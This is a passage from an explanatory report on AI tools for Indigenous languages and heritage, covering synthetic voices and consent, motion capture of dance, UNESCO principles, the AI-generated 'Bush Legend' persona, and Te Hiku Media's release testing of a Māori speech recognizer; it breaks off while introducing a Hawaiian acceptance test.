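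Those speakers should listen for particular sounds as well as general naturalness. The Haida voice tends to replace past-tense endings in *-n* with present-tense endings in *-ng*, because the present tense was more common in its training data. A learner could hear a pleasant, clear sentence in the wrong tense. The voice also does worse on single words than on whole sentences, which is a drawback for a talking dictionary.

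### Whose voice and which dialect

Aidan Pine, an intermediate speaker, recorded the Gitksan voice himself because no studio-quality recordings were publicly available. This was a reasonable way to test the method without taking up elders' time, but a school that adopted such a voice would be teaching children to sound like a learner.

A synthetic voice may pronounce words accurately and still be unsuitable for a classroom. Chan and Hammerly (2025), in *Evaluating Indigenous language speech synthesis for education*, asked five Ojibwe teachers to try a synthetic voice on a learning website. The teachers found its pronunciation accurate but its rhythm unnatural, so they considered it better suited to practising words than conversation. The only voice available was a middle-aged man's. The teachers wanted a child's voice and a woman's, the woman's partly because some students might have experienced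 trauma involving men. One teacher shows cartoons dubbed into Ojibwe, and her students find it hilarious that the characters sound so old. She discusses with her high school students how this reflects the fact that so many fluent speakers are elderly.

Some projects already offer a choice of voices. According to Divvun's *Text-to-speech*, the Norwegian group released one female and two male voices for Lule Sámi in 2024. Each extra voice requires finding another willing speaker and recording them for hours, so a small community may have to choose between adding a second voice and improving the first.

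Dialect can matter as much as age or sex. Māori *whakarongo*, "to listen", is *hakarongo* in the Ngāpuhi dialect and *whakaroko* in Ngāi Tahu's. In the University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025), Keegan argues that young people connect more strongly with the language when they hear their own dialect, though support in any dialect is better than none. The team recorded a well-known local authority on Māori reading thousands of sentences, and Keegan hopes other iwi (tribes) will use the project as a template.

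That choice raises the question of who has a say over the voice afterwards. Keegan told 1News' *What is real?* (2025) that the speaker legally gives up her rights to it. From a Māori perspective, Keegan asks who the voice's guardian is, and thinks the speaker's family, sub-tribe and tribe all have a say. That meant talking to three iwi, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, about protecting the voice for her children and later generations. The talks were unfinished in September 2025, when the voice was already in testing. It would be safer to hold them before recording, when the iwi would have more options if they disagreed.

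### What the voice may say and who may use it

A community can limit what a synthetic voice is used to say by publishing only a fixed set of generated clips. Pine and colleagues suggest this for the verb conjugator, partly because it stops strangers from typing something offensive for the voice to say in a small community where everyone would recognize the speaker. *Giving Voice to the Constitution* (2026) used a similar approach to produce audio of Peru's whole constitution in Quechua.

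Fixed clips still need checking, but a fluent speaker would take about 344 hours to listen to all 247,450 Kanien'kéha forms at five seconds each. A team would more realistically check sample clips for every ending and prefix, add a button for reporting mistakes, and leave out any pattern that the voice often mispronounces.

Letting people type any text is more useful to teachers, who constantly make new word lists, but it is also riskier. The Ojibwe voice pronounces text as typed, including misspellings. The endings *-yaan*, for "I", and *-yan*, for "you", differ only in vowel length, so a child who leaves out one letter will hear the wrong word pronounced correctly.

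The Ojibwe website gives this tool only to teachers. This is a good compromise in principle because a teacher can check a clip before sharing it, though all five teachers in the study described themselves as learners too. But none of them had heard of the tool before the study. It was four clicks from the home page, and several mistook the "Speak!" button for an instruction to talk. They were delighted that they could download the audio for students without internet access at home, but the website has no control over a clip once it is downloaded.

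The marking therefore has to be part of the file. A label beside the play button is lost when someone copies the clip into a flashcard. The word "synthetic" in the file name and embedded description will survive a little longer, and an inaudible watermark, which matching software can detect, may survive even if the file is renamed. A spoken notice suits a ten-minute story but would be longer than most dictionary entries. Synthetic clips, like machine-written sentences, should also be kept in a separate folder, or a later team may train a new voice on the old one's mistakes.

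### The voices of people who have died

In the late 1990s, five Kanien'kéha translators worked on 24 hours of recordings of parts of the Bible. By the time Pine and colleagues wanted to use them, Satewas Harvey Gabriel was the only reader still living. Community members told the team that using the voices of the dead would be inappropriate. The paper does not give their reasons. After removing those voices and some unsuitable clips, the team had 3.46 hours left, which was still enough to build a voice that listeners liked.

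Alper and colleagues acknowledge that researchers, rather than the community, started the Haida project. It uses recordings of Áljuhl (Erma Lawrence), who made most of them in 1974. Her immediate family gave oral permission to use them for education. The researchers kept the family informed and have not released the model. They justify the synthetic voice mainly by need, because Haida has fewer than ten fluent speakers and elders could not realistically record audio for a whole dictionary. The voice could also read aloud stories that the anthropologist John Swanton published in the early 1900s and that nobody has spoken for generations.

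The team tried to separate the language from the person by disguising Lawrence's voice. It cleaned the recordings with Adobe software and put about 50 of them through a voice changer from the company ElevenLabs. The linguist's overall score fell from 88.73% to 56.17%. The voice changer had turned *sg̱íw*, the word for an edible seaweed, into *spíw*, which is not a Haida word, and the trained voice had particular trouble with sounds that English lacks. This made the disguised voice unfit for teaching, and the accurate one sounds like Lawrence. For families considering this approach, disguising a voice may also involve sending recordings to another company.

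One of the Ojibwe teachers gave a more personal reason for synthesizing elders' voices: "We're losing our elders and we will lose their voices as well." But her example was an online dictionary where users choose which elder's recording to play. Real recordings can therefore meet much of the wish to keep elders' voices, without generating words they never said. Keegan sees reviving a past voice as a clear possibility where enough recordings exist.

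The main worry about synthetic voices is misuse. Cabin Radio's *Can AI be a tool for Indigenous language revitalization* reports a warning that someone could manipulate an elder's voice into saying something nasty. An elder who has died cannot deny the fake, correct a mispronounced word or refuse a new use, and a family's permission is only indirect evidence of what the elder would have wanted. Unless the speaker agreed to synthesis while alive, the cautious choice is to share the recordings without building the voice, because the family can still decide to build it later, but nobody can recall it once strangers have downloaded it.

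There are other ways to keep an elder present. The SENĆOŦEN team asked David Underwood to read, in his own voice, two stories first told by the elder Chris Paul. APTN News' *Keep the fire burning* (2025) describes a nearly life-size hologram of Elder Walter Peter, made by the First Nation of Na-Cho Nyäk Dun in Yukon. Peter has stood in front of the hologram and can give his own opinion of it.

Anyone recording a speaker for a new synthetic voice should ask her what should happen to it after she dies. She might let the school keep the clips she has approved but stop anyone from generating more, or leave the decision to a named relative. If the model contains only her voice, the office can delete the whole model, which is simpler than removing one speaker from a speech recognizer. The office should stop generating new audio as soon as she dies and wait to hear from her family, who may not want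 to hear her saying new sentences in the week of the funeral.

### Tools that play recordings and tools that generate speech

What a learning tool can get wrong depends largely on whether a person approved the words and sounds before the learner heard them.

| Tool | What it gives the learner | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SkoBot | A prerecorded clip | The robot plays the wrong clip, or the recording contains a mistake |
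| Read-along text | A recording of a reader, with each word highlighted in turn | The highlighting falls out of step |
| Talking verb conjugator | Synthetic audio of a fixed list of forms | A form that nobody checked is mispronounced |
| Pronunciation feedback | A judgment of the learner's own speech | The software marks a correct pronunciation as wrong |
| Voice chatbot | New sentences in a synthetic voice | The chatbot invents a word and the voice pronounces it convincingly |

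In NPR's *Meet the robots programmed by kids to speak their Indigenous languages* (2026), Danielle Boyer emphasizes that her SkoBots use neither synthetic speech nor generative AI. Holden Hoy, a 12-year-old in Michigan, programmed his SkoBot to greet people in Ojibwe and answer three questions in his own voice. The robot would repeat any mistake Hoy made in pronunciation, but a fluent speaker could find it by listening to three clips.

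Read-along texts are similarly safe because the learner hears the original reader. Software such as ReadAlong Studio, from Canada's National Research Council, aligns a recording with its transcript, much as a developer does before training a synthetic voice, but an alignment error here affects only which words are highlighted as the recording plays.

Te Hiku Media's app Rongo gives learners feedback on their Māori pronunciation. Such feedback usually relies on a speech recognizer that estimates how well each sound matches the expected one. Even if all the example audio is reliable, each judgment is new and no person has checked it. A recognizer trained mainly on speakers who say *whakarongo* might mark down a child who says *hakarongo*, as her grandmother does. A developer can reduce this risk by training on each dialect, accepting several pronunciations, and prompting the learner to listen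 again when the match is uncertain.

Chatbots carry the most risk because both the sentence and its pronunciation may be new. Boyer has seen ChatGPT invent words in Anishinaabemowin, the group of languages that includes Ojibwe. A good synthetic voice can make this worse. One option in the Waikato tool takes a spoken question, uses several systems, including AI, to produce an answer in Māori, and reads it aloud. Keegan is critical of what general chatbots say in Māori, and told 1News that the next step is to regain control of it. Until then, the tool could read out a chatbot's error in the voice of a respected local expert.

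Boyer's view is that "if we're not learning our language correctly, we shouldn't learn it at all." One of the Ojibwe teachers believes nearly the opposite, that "the only wrong way to speak your language" is not to speak it. Both positions make sense if they apply to different speakers. A child's mistake in conversation does little harm, and someone may correct it, but a machine can repeat the same mistake to every child who uses it.

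### Whether the tools produce speakers

Most of the evidence so far concerns whether people like the tools. Pine and colleagues asked listeners whether they would be comfortable with the voices they had heard being used online, for example in a dictionary, if no other recording existed. Five of the six Kanien'kéha listeners and seven of the twelve Gitksan listeners said yes, and the rest said maybe. Chan and Hammerly collected opinions and two lesson plans from teachers but did not test students. NPR reports that Boyer has mentored hundreds of children and that Hoy has been teaching his mother new things. These reports are encouraging, but they don't measure how much anyone can say in the language.

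There is some evidence that speech recognition helps learners of larger languages with pronunciation. In 2024 Thuy Thi-Nhu Ngo and colleagues pooled 15 studies of English learners and found that practising with speech recognition moderately improved their pronunciation. The benefit was large when learners practised with peers and small when they practised alone. English recognizers are much more accurate than those for most endangered languages, and someone can pronounce words well without being able to hold a conversation.

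National figures cannot settle the question either. Pine and colleagues cite census figures showing that the number of speakers of Indigenous languages in Canada grew by 8% between 1996 and 2016, with little support from digital technology. Feakins reports that the number who could hold a conversation fell by 4.3% between 2016 and 2021. The growth suggests that communities can gain speakers without such tools, but the later fall is not evidence of the tools' effect, since many elderly speakers died in those years.

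A language program could learn more by running its own small trial. It might give half of a beginners' class a talking phrasebook for three months and the other half a printed one, then have a fluent speaker talk with each student for five minutes without knowing who used which. With 20 students, the trial could detect only a large effect. The program should also count how often students speak to other people in the language, because a tool that improves their vowels but replaces a weekly visit to an elder may leave them worse off.

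### Practice and relationships

Some people doubt that software can pass on what matters most about a language. Alper and colleagues built the Haida voice, but they write that language work is also about "relationships, trust" and honouring the people who carried the teachings before. Sara Child, the Kwakiutl educator, says that decades of schooling have failed to produce Kwak'wala speakers who "carry the soul of the language", and blames teaching methods that do not fit Indigenous values. An app that drills vocabulary could easily repeat that failure.

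Kwak'wala grammar illustrates this argument. According to Feakins, a single word can indicate personal relationships, or whether the listener is within arm's reach of the speaker. Learners pick up such distinctions by standing next to someone or across the room from them. A phone can play the right form, but it has no family relationship to the learner and no information about where people are standing unless the user enters it.

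Many learners, however, have no fluent speaker nearby. Only a few percent of Kwakwaka'wakw people are fluent, and they live in widely scattered communities. The Ojibwe teachers have students whose families do not speak the language at home, so these students may hear it only from their teacher. Other learners are too self-conscious to practise in front of an elder, and a machine lets them make their first mistakes in private. Child wants Indigenous-led technology for reasons like these. She is working with Michael and Caroline Running Wolf on a virtual canoe journey through Kwakwaka'wakw territories, in which users must follow cultural protocols and ask permission to explore.

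The two positions conflict mainly when a tool takes time or money away from meetings with speakers. The Ojibwe teachers planned to avoid this. One group designed a phrasebook and the other a set of flashcards, both for students to use at home with their parents. Hearing a phrase repeatedly from a synthetic voice then prepares students to say it to someone.

*Text-to-speech on Edge Devices for Te Reo Māori and ‘Ōlelo Hawaiʻi* (2024) describes synthetic voices that were trained on only several hours of speech and run offline on low-powered devices. The team made the Māori voice for a person who does not speak, who can use it to talk to relatives in Māori. They made the Hawaiian voice for a person who is legally blind, who can use it to listen to Hawaiian text that nobody has recorded.

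## Recording and reconstructing songs, dances, crafts and ceremonies

Even an accurate transcript of a dance song may be of little use to someone who wants to perform it, because they also need to know the melody, the steps and the occasion, and often need another family's permission. Software can now capture some of the sound and movement, and can also generate sound and movement that no one performed.

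### What the 2003 Convention protects

UNESCO's 2003 Convention gives governments duties to protect living practices. It covers oral traditions (including language as their vehicle), performing arts, rituals and festivals, knowledge of nature, and traditional crafts. It excludes practices that conflict with human rights. UNESCO's *Basic Texts of the 2003 Convention* (2018) defines "safeguarding" as keeping a practice viable, and documentation is only one way to do that. By this definition, a government that films a dance has not safeguarded it if the last dancers give it up.

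Article 15 of UNESCO's 2003 Convention for the Safeguarding of the Intangible Cultural Heritage requires governments to "endeavour to ensure the widest possible participation" of the communities, groups and individuals who keep a practice going, and to involve them in managing it. It does not give those communities, groups or individuals a veto. More than 90% of UNESCO's member states had joined the Convention by 2018, but Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States had still not joined in 2024. The Convention also leaves countries' intellectual property obligations unchanged, so a weaver whose pattern a company prints on T-shirts gains no new right to sue.

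In 2015 the Convention's governing committee adopted twelve ethical principles, which apply to organizations and individuals as well as governments. HKU Centre for Civil Society and Governance's *Ethical Principles for Safeguarding ICH* explains that disrespect for communities had continued after 2003, for example when businesses used heritage recordings without the permission of the people concerned or any benefit to them. The fourth principle requires "free, prior, sustained and informed consent" for all dealings with a community. Under the seventh, the people who create a practice should benefit when others record or adapt it. Under the tenth, they should have a significant role in deciding what threatens the practice, including misrepresentation and removal from its context.

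The principles are explicitly aspirational, and UNESCO intended them as a basis for more specific codes. Jacobs (2016), in *The Spirit of the Convention*, reports that the committee also told UNESCO's staff to build an online ethics toolkit. A museum that wants the principles to bind an AI supplier has to write them into the contract.

### How software processes sound and patterns

To separate a singer from the crackle of an old recording, software first makes a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy by frequency and time. For each cell of the chart, a model estimates what fraction of the energy came from the voice. If a cell holds 10 units and the estimate is 0.7, the software assigns 7 units to the singer and 3 to everything else. It then turns the singer's share back into audio.

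Developers train such models on clean recordings to which they have added noise. They often score the result with the signal-to-distortion ratio:

SDR = 10 × log₁₀(energy of the true voice / energy of the error)

The signal-to-distortion ratio compares the energy of the true voice with the energy of the error in the restored version, so an error with 1% of the voice's energy gives 20 decibels. Calculating it requires a clean recording of the voice, which doesn't exist for a singer recorded in 1890. Developers therefore calculate published scores on recordings they damaged themselves, and these scores are weak evidence of how a model will treat an unfamiliar style. For example, many makers of the Zimbabwean *mbira* attach shells or bottle caps to make the instrument buzz. A model trained on piano and pop songs could easily remove the buzz as if it were damage.

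Classifiers divide a probability of 1 among a fixed list of labels, so they assign a label even to an object that fits none of them. The Māori *pūtōrino* can be blown like a flute or like a trumpet, but a classifier whose only labels are "flute" and "trumpet" will assign it one of the two. A classifier may still help an archivist sort 5,000 photographs of baskets, provided it has an "unknown" category and weavers check the results.

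Weavers may not be involved early enough to choose the labels. AIthropology Lab describes a review of 382 papers on AI and built heritage, such as monuments and archaeological sites, in which engineering and computer science dominated and community perspectives were less prominent. China accounted for 44% of the papers, while Africa and South America barely appeared. The review covered only English-language papers in one database and did not focus on crafts such as basketry, but its warning that models can carry one region's assumptions about authenticity to another probably applies to them too.

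Software can also fill gaps in recordings. In 2023 Eloi Moliner and Vesa Välimäki used a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it in steps, to fill gaps of up to 300 milliseconds in music. That is about the length of a short note, and the surrounding sound strongly limits what could have been there. A model can also fill in a missing 30-second verse, but that gap is a hundred times as long, so the model would be composing new music.

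### From a dancer's video to a moving skeleton

AIST++, a dance dataset that Ruilong Li and colleagues published in 2021, shows what motion capture from ordinary video involves. They built it from a Japanese research institute's videos of professional dancers performing ten styles, including breaking, krump and house. Nine cameras had filmed each dance from different sides. The dataset has 1,408 sequences by 30 dancers, averaging about 13 seconds each and totalling 5.2 hours.

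The software first marked 17 points on the dancer's body in every frame: the nose, eyes, ears, shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles. A single picture shows only that a point, such as the wrist, lies somewhere along a line running out from the camera. With several cameras, the software can estimate the point's position by finding where the lines come closest to meeting. The team also had to estimate where the cameras stood, because the original videos came without exact camera positions. Finally, the software fitted a standard digital body to the points, which keeps the limbs a constant length and makes the movement smoother.

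To check the result, the team projected the 3D points back into each picture and measured their distance from the points the software had confidently detected. If the projected wrist is at (812, 430) and the software detected it at (816, 433), the error is √(4² + 3²), or 5 pixels. The average error was 6.2 pixels in pictures 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high. If a dancer 1.7 metres tall takes up 700 pixels of the height, that is about 1.5 centimetres.

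This figure measures agreement between the cameras more than accuracy. If the software misplaced a hip under a loose shirt in the same way in every view, the error would still be low. A stricter test compares the software's estimate with the positions of markers attached to the body. Dario Pavllo and colleagues did this in 2019 for a method that needs only one camera, and found an average error of 46.8 millimetres per joint. Their test videos showed activities such as walking and eating, so a village office filming a fast dance on one phone should expect larger errors.

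The skeleton also has no fingers, toes or facial expression. This may be tolerable for house dancing, but hula dancers use their hands to help tell the story, and many South and Southeast Asian dances have named finger positions. Finger tracking exists, but it can fail when the dancer wears long sleeves or holds a fan. Before paying for motion capture, an office could show a teacher a silent ten-second clip of the skeleton moving and ask which dance it is and what looks wrong.

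A learner also needs context that more accurate tracking would not supply. Breakers normally respond to an opponent in front of a ring of spectators, whereas AIST++ consists of solos in a studio. Joint positions also do not show that breaking and krump came largely from Black and Latino communities in the United States. The gaps would be more serious for a ceremonial dance. The file would not show that the dance follows a burial, that the drummer waits for a particular elder to stand, or that only one family may lead it. Somebody has to ask about the occasion, the audience, the teacher and the right to perform, and keep the answers with the video.

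Li and colleagues soon used the dancers' movements in the dataset to train a model that generates new choreography from two seconds of movement and a piece of music. A dancer who agrees to have a lesson filmed has not, by doing so, agreed to have their movements used to train such a model.

### Restoring, reconstructing and generating

People often call all of this work "bringing a tradition back to life", which hides the difference between hearing a singer more clearly and hearing something she never sang. Three acts need separate permission and separate labels:

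| Act | What happens | A suitable label | Who may authorize it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring a recording | Software reduces noise or corrects the speed | "Wax cylinder, 1905. Noise reduced in 2026. Untreated copy available." | The people with rights in the recording, including the singer's family or people |
| Reconstructing a missing part | A person or model supplies what the source lacks | "0:42 to 0:51 is a reconstruction. Approved by [names]." | The people entitled to perform the piece |
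| Generating something new | A model makes a new work from patterns in older ones | "New work made with AI by [name] in 2026, using [sources]." | The maker, together with whoever holds the songs or designs used |

Even restoring an old recording involves choices, such as the playback speed. If a collector recorded a cylinder at 144 turns a minute and a technician plays it at 160, the song comes out 11% faster and nearly two semitones too high. An elder who knows the song may be better at setting the speed than any software. The archive should always keep the untreated transfer, because a later restorer will have better tools and may disagree with the earlier choices.

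Some noise-removal software also reconstructs sound without notifying the user. A generative model can replace a consonant obscured by hiss with one that is likely given its training data, much as a speech recognizer can transcribe a word nobody said. If the software can add sound, rather than only reduce or adjust what is already on the cylinder, the archive should label the passage as reconstructed, however good it sounds.

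Suppose three photographs and a diary are all that remain of a dance. Software can move a digital body smoothly from one pose to the next, but the dancers may have jumped, turned or stood still for a minute between those poses. Descendants may reasonably decide to perform the software's version, and after 20 years it may be their dance. A label marking the movements that software added matters most to people who later want to know which ones came from the photographs.

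An old recording can also be the basis for new work that is clearly distinct from restoration. Jeremy Dutcher, a musician from Tobique First Nation in Canada, based the 2018 album *Wolastoqiyik Lintuwakonawa* on wax-cylinder recordings of Wolastoqiyik singers from the early twentieth century, and sings and plays piano alongside them. The album did not depend on generative AI, but an artist who used AI could be just as open about which sounds are old, which are new and who made the new ones.

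As with speech recordings, approval for one use does not cover another. A family may want a recording of its grandmother's lullaby cleaned up but object strongly to software composing a second verse.

### When wide access is the harm

Showing or playing some knowledge to the wrong person does harm, even if the copy is perfect and the credit is correct. A ceremony may be only for initiated men, a song only for women, and a story told only in winter. The Convention asks governments to respect customary limits on access, and under the fifth ethical principle this applies "even where these may limit broader public access".

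In 1976, Pitjantjatjara men asked a court in Australia's Northern Territory to stop the sale of a book by the anthropologist Charles Mountford. The book described secret sites and objects that Pitjantjatjara men had shown him decades earlier. The men told the court that their society would suffer if women, children and uninitiated men saw the contents. The court stopped the book's sale in the territory because Mountford had received the knowledge in confidence. The men could bring this claim without owning a copyright, but they had to act before the book had spread.

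AI makes such limits harder to keep. An archive can restrict a winter story to the winter months, but a model trained on the story can draw on it all year. A tool that transcribes and tags a whole collection may make the name of a secret ceremony publicly searchable. Restoration can also do harm by making restricted material intelligible in a recording that nobody could make out before. People who prepare training data see the material too, so a company that has annotators trace the dancers' joints in a men's ceremony may be showing it to people who are not allowed to watch it.

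Restricted material should therefore stay out of AI training and bulk processing. If the people responsible for a damaged recording want it restored, someone entitled to hear it can do the work on an offline computer or sit beside the technician. The people responsible should also approve the catalogue entry and any preview picture, since either alone may reveal too much. Traditional Knowledge Labels can mark a restriction for visitors, but access to the file must still be blocked.

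IC Magazine's *Indigenous Futures in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Sonajharia Minz, an Oraon computer scientist from India, became co-chair of a UNESCO programme on Indigenous knowledge. Her role includes guiding the development of AI systems that can store, share and return cultural heritage securely. Returning a recording can conflict with sharing it, so such a system would need to let a community take its material back without opening it to anyone else.

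### AI-generated Aboriginal art and personas

In 2025 several history-themed Facebook pages shared a picture of an enormous painted figure on a cliff in Western Australia. They captioned it as ancient rock art of the Wandjina, a creation spirit associated with rain and sacred to peoples of the Kimberley region. Kirsty Burgu, a Ngarinyin Worrorra artist interviewed in *AI-generated Aboriginal art fakes 'disrespectful and upsetting'* (Dirga, 2025), thought it looked nothing like her people's paintings. The figure had six fingers and lacked the halo that stands for rain clouds. The archaeologist Sven Ouzman added that Wandjina are usually painted inside rock shelters, and have large eyes and no mouth.

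A better image generator would correct those errors, but its images would still cause offence. Ouzman explained that, for its custodians, a Wandjina is an ancestral being present in the rock, so misrepresenting it "does violence to the being". A flawless fake might be worse, because it would be harder to spot and would still lack the custodians' permission.

The dispute that drew the most attention in early 2026 concerned "Jarren", a fictional character who presents videos about Australian animals under the name Bush Legend. He looks Aboriginal, sometimes wears body paint, and speaks over didgeridoo music. His creator, Keagan Mason, is a non-Indigenous man living in New Zealand. The accounts had about 92,000 followers on Facebook, 89,000 on Instagram and 25,000 on TikTok, and many followers apparently believed that Jarren was real.

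Mason defended the project in Te Ao Māori News' *Man behind ‘digital blackface’ controversy revealed as living in NZ* (2026), saying that it was about wildlife and did not speak for any culture, and that he had always labelled it clearly. Peter-Lucas Jones of Te Hiku Media replied that, whatever Mason's intentions, "it's not their story to tell". Tamika Worrell, who teaches critical Indigenous studies at Macquarie University in Sydney, called the character AI-generated blackface used to seek profit and cultural authority.

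The evidence on labelling is mixed, but mostly unfavourable to Mason. Te Ao Māori News' *No Mob, No Country* (2026) found that his page descriptions mentioned AI-generated visuals. But *Social media accounts featuring AI-generated Indigenous host slammed as 'digital Blackface'* (Guenzler, 2026) reports that the videos had no AI label on Facebook or Instagram, and that filters on the pages deleted comments calling the videos AI-generated. The pages also sold subscriptions for about $3 a month. In an earlier project, Mason used AI-generated Māori presenters to deliver invented news. His claim that Jarren represents no culture is hard to accept, because the paint and the music make the character look like an authority on the bush.

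Terri Janke, a Wuthathi, Yadhaigana and Meriam lawyer, said that digital stand-ins take space from real Indigenous rangers. Reconciliation SA's *Beyond appropriation* makes the same argument about Aboriginal people trying to build an audience for their own shows. Nobody seems to have measured how many viewers or jobs real presenters lost. Corey Tutt, the Kamilaroi founder of the organization Deadly Science, was more troubled by AI images that resemble people who have died. Live Science's *Indigenous TikTok star 'Bush Legend' is actually AI-generated*, by an Indigenous writer, notes racist public comments that praised Jarren while denigrating real Indigenous people.

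Artists elsewhere have similar worries. For *Nuu-chah-nulth artists speak out against AI-generated art and fashion models*, O’Malley (2026) interviewed Koyah Morgan-Banke, a 20-year-old model and formline designer from the Toquaht and Secwépemc First Nations in Canada. Morgan-Banke studies neuroscience and is excited about AI for data analysis, but finds it "horrifying" in creative work, where she already competes with computer-generated models for jobs.

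### Which laws and platform rules applied

The clearest rule in the Bush Legend case was Meta's own, which, according to Guenzler, may require a label on realistic video or audio made with AI, with possible penalties for omitting it. Meta's systems often failed to detect Mason's videos. Full compliance would have met only part of the objection, because viewers would have known that Jarren was artificial, but no Aboriginal community would have gained a say in the character. An earlier dispute concerned AI-generated images of "Aboriginal" people for sale on Adobe's stock-image site.

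Copyright gives little help because it does not protect style, so a new image that copies no identifiable painting will usually be lawful. Australians use the term Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property for a people's wider interest in its art, stories and symbols. EconoTimes' *Australian Artist Warns AI Could Undermine First Nations Artists’ Control* (2026) reports that Australian law does not recognize this interest as a right, though existing laws cover parts of it. In a 1998 case, a court held that the Ganalbingu artist John Bulun Bulun owed his people a duty to respect their law when using his painting. That duty arose from his relationship with them, which a stranger using an image generator does not have.

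Consumer law may be more useful when something is sold. In 2019 an Australian court fined the souvenir company Birubi Art A$2.3 million for presenting goods made in Indonesia as Aboriginal work. A seller of AI-generated "Aboriginal paintings" would run a similar risk. Consumer law is harder to apply to a free video, and no court appears to have ruled on Jarren.

Fake goods were a problem before generative AI. EconoTimes cites official estimates that Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander art and craft brought in at least A$250 million in 2019–20, and that buyers spent up to A$54 million on products by non-Indigenous makers. AI could make such products cheaper to design, but these figures don't measure that effect.

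Australia's debate is mainly about training AI on copyrighted work. The government has ruled out an exception that would let companies mine this work without permission, and prefers voluntary licensing. In November 2026, a parliamentary committee on AI published a final report with more than 40 recommendations (Dynamic Business, *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*). It backed payment for creators whose work trains AI, and the music rights body APRA AMCOS welcomed its finding that creators must keep control of their work. A law firm is exploring a class action. In *AI is learning from creators' work*, Bansal (2026) thinks neither the report nor the possible class action has answered the hard question yet.

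Licensing would help a living painter whose canvases are in a training set more than it would help the custodians of the Wandjina, because payments normally go to copyright holders and nobody holds copyright in an ancient sacred figure. Custodians may also want to refuse the use altogether, and a payment scheme that puts a price on every use could make that harder.

### Indigenous artists who use AI

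Some Indigenous artists use AI themselves and do not want outsiders to decide which tools suit their culture. Suzanne Kite, an Oglala Lakota artist, has performed with a long braid of hair fitted with sensors, and a machine-learning program turns the braid's movements into sound. In the 2018 essay *Making Kin with the Machines*, Kite, Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista and Archer Pechawis drew on Lakota, Hawaiian and Cree thought to ask what good relations between people and AI might be. Kira Xonorika, a Paraguayan artist of Guaraní descent, makes images and video with generative AI.

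Artists objected to being confined to older forms before these tools existed. In 2006 the Tlingit and Unangax̂ artist Nicholas Galanin made two videos, one of a street dancer moving to a traditional Tlingit song and the other of a Tlingit dancer in regalia performing to electronic music. Galanin has written that culture cannot be contained as it unfolds. A gallery that welcomes carved masks from Tlingit artists but treats their software as inauthentic is judging them by its own idea of what a Tlingit artist should make.

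UNESCO's texts support the artists on this point. The Convention describes heritage as "constantly recreated", and under the eighth ethical principle, authenticity and exclusivity should not be obstacles to safeguarding it. These texts do not excuse Bush Legend, because the complaint against Mason was that he had no connection with the people his character resembled and was not accountable to them. Under Jones's test of whose story it is, an Aboriginal filmmaker could create an AI presenter with her community's agreement, even if some of its elders disliked the result.

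But being Indigenous does not give an artist permission to use other peoples' designs. A Lakota artist has no more authority over the Wandjina than Mason has, and a commercial image generator may mix designs from many peoples in one picture without showing where they came from. An artist who wants to avoid this can train a small model on her own drawings, or on designs her family has agreed to share. The results will probably be less varied, but she will be able to name everyone whose work went into them.

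## Checking output before release and correcting false material

An artist who trains a model on her own drawings can look at every picture it generates and throw away the bad ones. A speech recognizer or chatbot produces far more than its developers can check, so they have to decide in advance which mistakes would stop them from releasing it.

### How Te Hiku Media held back its own recognizer

Te Hiku Media is a broadcaster accountable to five tribes in the Far North of New Zealand. It improved its Māori speech recognizer, then refused to release a version that scored better than the previous one (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024, *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*).

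The recognizer's word error rate fell from 27% to 10% as the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000. The team also switched to a newer model design during that time, so the extra data may not explain the whole improvement.

Three or four data scientists and engineers study each new version's error rate on a fixed set of sentences, and two or three data and language specialists read its transcripts. The two groups then meet. The specialists have sometimes found that a version with a lower error rate produced worse Māori, and vice versa.

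The trouble began when the team tried to fix a flaw in the speech recognizer. When a second person spoke in an interview, the recognizer tended to drop their words and resume only when the first speaker returned. The team built a 60-minute test from a radio news program whose four-minute segments usually include a presenter and two interview clips. They tested the recognizer on whole segments and on pieces of under 60 seconds, the length of the longest training clip. To train the model on changes of speaker, they joined recordings of different speakers end to end and added them to the training data.

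The next version handled changes of speaker better and had a lower error rate. But many native speakers in the Far North pronounce *wh* as *h*, although they still write *wh*. Earlier versions correctly wrote *whakarongo* ("to listen") when someone said *hakarongo*, but the new version did so only sometimes. It turned *whakamua* ("forward") into *haka mua*. *Haka* means to perform or dance, and the two words together make no sense. The specialists were not satisfied, so the team did not release it.

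The recognizer had also begun to confuse *ko* and *kua*, which can both mark tense at the start of a sentence. Either word gave a grammatical result, so the team planned to fix this in a later version and would not have delayed the release for it. Leoni and colleagues call the *wh* requirement a "necessary" condition and the *ko* problem a "sufficient" one. "Blocking" and "non-blocking" are clearer names, since in ordinary logic a sufficient condition would by itself justify release. For Te Hiku, a fault blocks release if it produces ungrammatical text, misrepresents the people the tool is for, or is likely to upset them.

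That rule suits a general transcription tool, but another user might sort the same faults differently. A linguist studying how Māori speakers express time could tolerate *haka mua*, which is obviously wrong, but be badly misled by a plausible *kua* that nobody said.

The team suspected that the *wh* fault came from 930 hours of English recordings, which it had added so that the recognizer would work in both languages. In English words such as "happy", the sound *h* goes with the letter *h*, which may have weakened what the model had learned about northern Māori. The team added about 90 hours from its Kōrero Māori project, which has many regional voices, and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between languages. The specialists then agreed to the release, and the error rate improved again.

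The diagnosis is still a guess, since the team made both additions together and reports no test without the English. Leoni and colleagues also don't publish how often the recognizer got northern *wh* wrong before and after. The decision to hold the release depended on language specialists who could recognize the fault and whose objection was enough to stop the engineers, not on a confirmed diagnosis or an error rate.

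### Why the average improved anyway

A better overall score can hide a serious fault. Suppose a test has 10,000 words, including 100 *wh* words in a northern pronunciation. The new version gets 80 of those 100 wrong by splitting each into two words, which counts as one wrong word and one added word.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 100 northern *wh* words | 5 | 160 |
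| Errors on the other 9,900 words | 995 | 700 |
| Word error rate | 10% | 8.6% |

Anyone choosing by the bottom row would pick the new version, even though it fails on most of these words. Giving northern speech more weight in the average would help a little, but a large enough gain elsewhere could still offset poor results there. Setting a separate pass mark for northern speech avoids this problem.

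### An acceptance test for Hawaiian

A school that teaches in Hawaiian might want software to caption its classroom recordings. Hawaiian spelling marks glottal stops with the *ʻokina* and long vowels with a line, and Whisper often missed both. People from the island of Niʻihau often say *t* where standard spelling has *k*, much as northern Māori speakers say *h* for *wh*. A short test could look like this:

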